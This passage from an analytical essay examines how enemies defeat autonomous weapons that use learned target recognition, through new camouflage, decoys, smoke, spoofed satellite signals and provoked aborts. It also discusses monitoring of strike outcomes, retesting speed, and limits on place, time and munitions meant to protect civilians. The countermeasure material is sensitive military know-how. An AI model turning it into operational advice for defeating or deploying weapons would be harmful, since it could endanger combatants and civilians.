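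The software can change much faster than the fleet. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes how new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones in 2022. Volunteers retrained the software on new images, and the drones had a working update within days. Patt, again relying on Watling, says a new weapon in Ukraine is at its most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. He adds that units able to reprogram their own drones succeed about 50% of the time, while those that depend on distant suppliers struggle to reach 20%.

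These are broad estimates of military success, and they don't measure how often learned guidance strikes the wrong object. But even if the true figure were two months rather than two weeks, an enemy could make a recogniser outdated long before the safety review that British rules require every two years.

Developers hope that more data will help. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train drones. A South Korean anti-tank missile was trained on about 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of film. They question whether that is enough. The Ukrainian archive is at least 50,000 times longer, but it can show only the camouflage and decoys that someone has already used.

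### How an enemy finds the gap

A test usually measures an average over many conditions, while an enemy needs only one condition in which the weapon fails. The earlier example had 1,296 combinations of terrain, light, weather and other parameters. Suppose a weapon always fails in 13 of them and never in the rest. If all the combinations are equally common, its failure rate is about 1%. An enemy who discovers one of the 13 and can recreate it raises the rate to 100%.

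If the enemy tries combinations at random without repeating any, and can see the result each time, finding one of the 13 takes an average of 93 attacks. An army that fires the weapon ten times a day would give the enemy that many in under ten days, but if it fires the weapon only five times in the whole war, the enemy might never find the weakness. How long a domain lasts therefore depends partly on how often the army uses the weapon.

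The enemy can't create every combination of conditions, though. Smoke and netting are cheap, but the enemy can't change the time of day, and changing some features of a target would put it at a disadvantage. A missile that flew as slowly as a light aircraft to avoid recognition would be much easier to shoot down. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles as an example of autonomous weapons that can be highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours". A target profile based on what the enemy's weapon must do to work is harder to defeat than one based on paint and outline.

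Another reply, from *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, is that the mistakes of a reliable weapon used against equipment are fairly predictable. If it sometimes mistakes excavators for tanks, commanders can keep it away from building sites. This works while the recogniser stays the same. Once engineers retrain it to recognise tanks under new camouflage, it may start to mistake something else for a tank.

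Most enemies want a weapon to miss, not to hit civilians, but a weapon that misses may hit civilians anyway. A JDAM that falls a kilometre off target in open desert probably just wastes a bomb, but in a city it could hit a block of flats.

### Whether anyone notices

Novelty monitors are least reliable against objects that resemble the weapon's targets, and an enemy can keep using whatever gets past them. But an army can also detect a weapon's failures by watching the results of its strikes, as Ukraine did with Excalibur.

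Monitoring hits works well for detecting a collapse in accuracy. Suppose an army investigates whenever at most one of ten observed shells hits. If the true hit rate is still 55%, the army will investigate needlessly about 0.5% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 6%, it will investigate 88% of the time.

The third premise is strongest for strikes on the wrong object, which are much harder to notice than failures to destroy a target. Suppose the share of such strikes rises from 1% to 5%, and the army investigates after four in 100. It will catch the rise about 74% of the time, but only after observers have correctly identified what each of the 100 strikes hit. On a drone's video, a burning civilian lorry can look much like a burning military one. An army may therefore notice quickly that a weapon has stopped destroying its targets, but take a long time to notice that it has begun to kill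 civilians, or never notice.

### Whether armies keep to their limits

Patriot's crews abandoned the limit on automatic mode when it got in their way, and Ukraine has a much stronger motive to do the same. Many of its drones already keep operating after losing contact, the opposite of a fallback that holds fire. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), citing a New Scientist article, relays one developer's claim that drones in a combat experiment about two years earlier flew into a set area, lost contact, and then found and attacked targets by themselves. Searchers later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. That doesn't establish what else the drones attacked, and the technology has not spread widely.

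Even so, more than four years into the war, people still choose most targets. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) says that every drone needs at least one operator, although operators are scarce. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* quotes a Ukrainian analyst who says that Ukrainian drones pursue a target after losing the link, and the article adds that people still do most of the target selection.

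This restraint may be due more to poor technology than to law. A drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. He expected drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to become more common. Radio jamming cannot cut the operator's link to these drones, so it does not always force an army towards autonomy.

Armies also have a selfish reason to keep some limits. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to endanger friendly forces or civilians. Commanders are likely to respect a limit that protects their own troops, but they don't have this incentive when a limit protects only civilians in enemy territory.

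People can also become less careful when they trust a test figure. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch report which found that the M85's promised low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the weapon less carefully. This is a campaigning organisation's interpretation, but it is the most direct evidence that a test result can give false assurance.

### Limits that work when recognition fails

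Limits on time and on the number of munitions cap the harm even if the enemy defeats the recogniser completely. In the earlier desert example, civilian vehicles enter the square at an average rate of one every five hours. If each carries five people, and every munition that meets a vehicle kills all of them, the expected number of deaths over half an hour is about 0.5. If the recogniser works as tested and wrongly flags 2% of vehicles, the figure is 0.01. The enemy can therefore increase the expected deaths at most fiftyfold, unless more civilians arrive.

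A six-hour mission with two munitions would raise the worst case from 0.5 to about 5.2 deaths. In a town the square would always contain vehicles, so shortening the mission would help little and the number of munitions would matter more. Each munition could destroy at most one full bus, so carrying two instead of 20 would reduce the maximum from 20 buses to two. A cap on munitions makes the worst case calculable but does not make the attack lawful, because it could still be indiscriminate on the ICRC's strict reading.

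How well the cap holds also depends on how the weapon enforces it. A geographic limit is weaker than a limit on time or munitions because it usually relies on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, resists jamming better because it also uses two other navigation systems, one of which matches the terrain below with a stored map. Planners can add a physical limit by loading only enough fuel for the mission.

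Some settings also have few civilians for long periods. The open sea far from ports and shipping lanes has no buildings and few people, and civilians can't move in overnight. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so a drone that hunts Shahed drones there is unlikely to meet an airliner. Civilians do sometimes cross the sea, and in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. An enemy can also still build new decoys in a quiet setting, but striking a decoy far from any civilian mostly wastes a munition.

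### Retesting at the enemy's pace

West and colleagues want armies to update learned systems within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. Retraining that fast may be possible, but testing takes longer. At 100 trials a day, testers need three days for the 300 failure-free trials that support a 1% failure rate in one combination of conditions. In two weeks they could cover four combinations. If the enemy needs only two weeks to respond, testers can retest a narrow domain in time, such as two types of radar in open desert by day, but not a broad one.

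Faster retesting also does not remove the danger that an army will use the weapon before noticing a new countermeasure. Suppose a new countermeasure appears every 14 days, the army takes three days to notice it, and the weapon then stays grounded for ten days until a new version passes its tests. Cutting those ten days to two would make the weapon available for 12 days in every 14 instead of four. But in both cases the army would use it for three days in conditions that nobody has tested, and only faster detection would shorten that period.

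Changing software quickly can introduce errors. West and colleagues warn that units which modify their own software may skip quality checks and end up with different versions of the same system, so they propose specialist support teams. Patt, who argues for much faster software approval, is right that a slow process can leave a force with an obsolete weapon. But for a learned weapon, the quickest safe response to a new decoy is often to order a narrower approved domain the same day, which requires no new software, and widen it again after testing.

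### The alternatives have weaknesses too

Every weapon faces countermeasures, and commanders have never refused to use radar or guided bombs because an enemy might jam them. An autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise use. When jamming made its guided rockets less accurate, Ukraine's military command asked in January 2024 for M26 rockets, which are unguided and so unaffected by jamming. Each rocket scatters 644 bomblets with no self-destruct mechanism, and a full launcher load scatters 7,728. Norwegian People's Aid, in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, considers a failure rate of at least 20% realistic for two closely related types. At that rate, one launcher load would leave more than 1,500 duds.

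A learned weapon that an enemy can sometimes fool might well do less harm than a shell whose guidance can be jammed, but its mistakes are of a different kind. A jammed shell usually lands within some distance of the point that a person chose, so planners can estimate the area at risk. A fooled recogniser can direct the weapon at any object within its reach. The case for accepting such a weapon is therefore strongest when its place, time and number of strikes are tightly limited, because those limits also limit the area at risk.

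### Aborts that the enemy provokes

A weapon that holds fire after every alarm is easy to defend against, because the enemy only has to trigger the monitor with netting, smoke or jamming. If half the munitions abort, the attacker needs twice as many to carry out the same number of attacks, and if nine in ten abort, it needs ten times as many. These aborts, the enemy's second-best result, create pressure to loosen the monitor, which can lead to civilian deaths.

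Attackers already try to trigger fallbacks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes false satellite signals that make a drone register an altitude much higher than its real one, so that it destroys itself. One reconnaissance drone, the Ghost Dragon, resists this by comparing the satellite signal with its other sensors. A weapon should make the same check before any irreversible fallback, because a munition with a false position might explode over a village instead of the empty spot its planners chose. A weapon needs much less evidence to hold fire. If smoke makes a munition hold fire, and it circles and looks again when the smoke clears, the enemy gains only a delay.

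An enemy that provokes an abort doesn't always defeat the mission. If a radar crew switches off its set to make the munition hold fire, the aircrews on the raid still get the half-hour without radar that they wanted. Netting is more of a problem, since the radar may keep working beneath it.

The enemy can also provoke an abort by bringing civilians to the target. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as a shield, but it also requires the attacker to keep meeting its own duties towards them when the enemy breaks that rule. The law may require the abort even though it frustrates the attacker, so engineers should not treat every provoked abort as a fault.

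### What to keep secret

A published domain helps the enemy most when it reveals the values of the limits that are easiest to defeat. An enemy who learns that each mission lasts half an hour can hide until the munitions are gone. One who learns that testers used only two types of decoy can build a third, and one who reads "visibility above 3 km" knows how much smoke to make.

Keeping a limit secret can delay an enemy from exploiting it, but not for long if the weapon is heavily used. Russia learned how to jam Excalibur shells by encountering them in combat. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that stay secure even when an enemy knows how they work. Reviewers could similarly ask whether each limit would still protect civilians if the enemy had read it. A limit that fails this test may still be worth having, but only for a short period.

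Too much secrecy also hides mistakes. King and colleagues could explain the gap between the M85's tests and its record in Lebanon partly because Norway had released its trial data. Most states and manufacturers refuse to release theirs. A state could publish its limits on area, duration and number of strikes, along with its test methods and the number of trials. It could keep image thresholds and decoy types secret, but show them to reviewers who do not answer to the people who want the weapon in service.

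### Which bounds survive

| Kind of bound | What the enemy can do | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, number of munitions, size of warhead | Very little after launch | Well, even if the recogniser fails |
| Place | Falsify satellite signals | Well, if the munition has another way to check its position |
| Sparse setting, such as open sea | Move targets closer to civilians | Well, while someone keeps watch on the area |
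| Target profile based on speed or another feature the target needs | Change it only at a military cost; imitate it with decoys | Fairly well |
| Visibility | Make smoke | Only if the munition measures its own image quality and holds fire |
| Tested types of decoy, camouflage and jamming | Invent a new type | Until the first new type appears |

An approval can set limits on place, duration and number of strikes that last for years, on the assumption that the recogniser may fail completely. But permission that depends on good recognition should expire after weeks in an active war, unless new trials and observed strikes support renewing it. Once that permission has lapsed, commanders should not launch attacks that would be lawful only if the recogniser works as tested.
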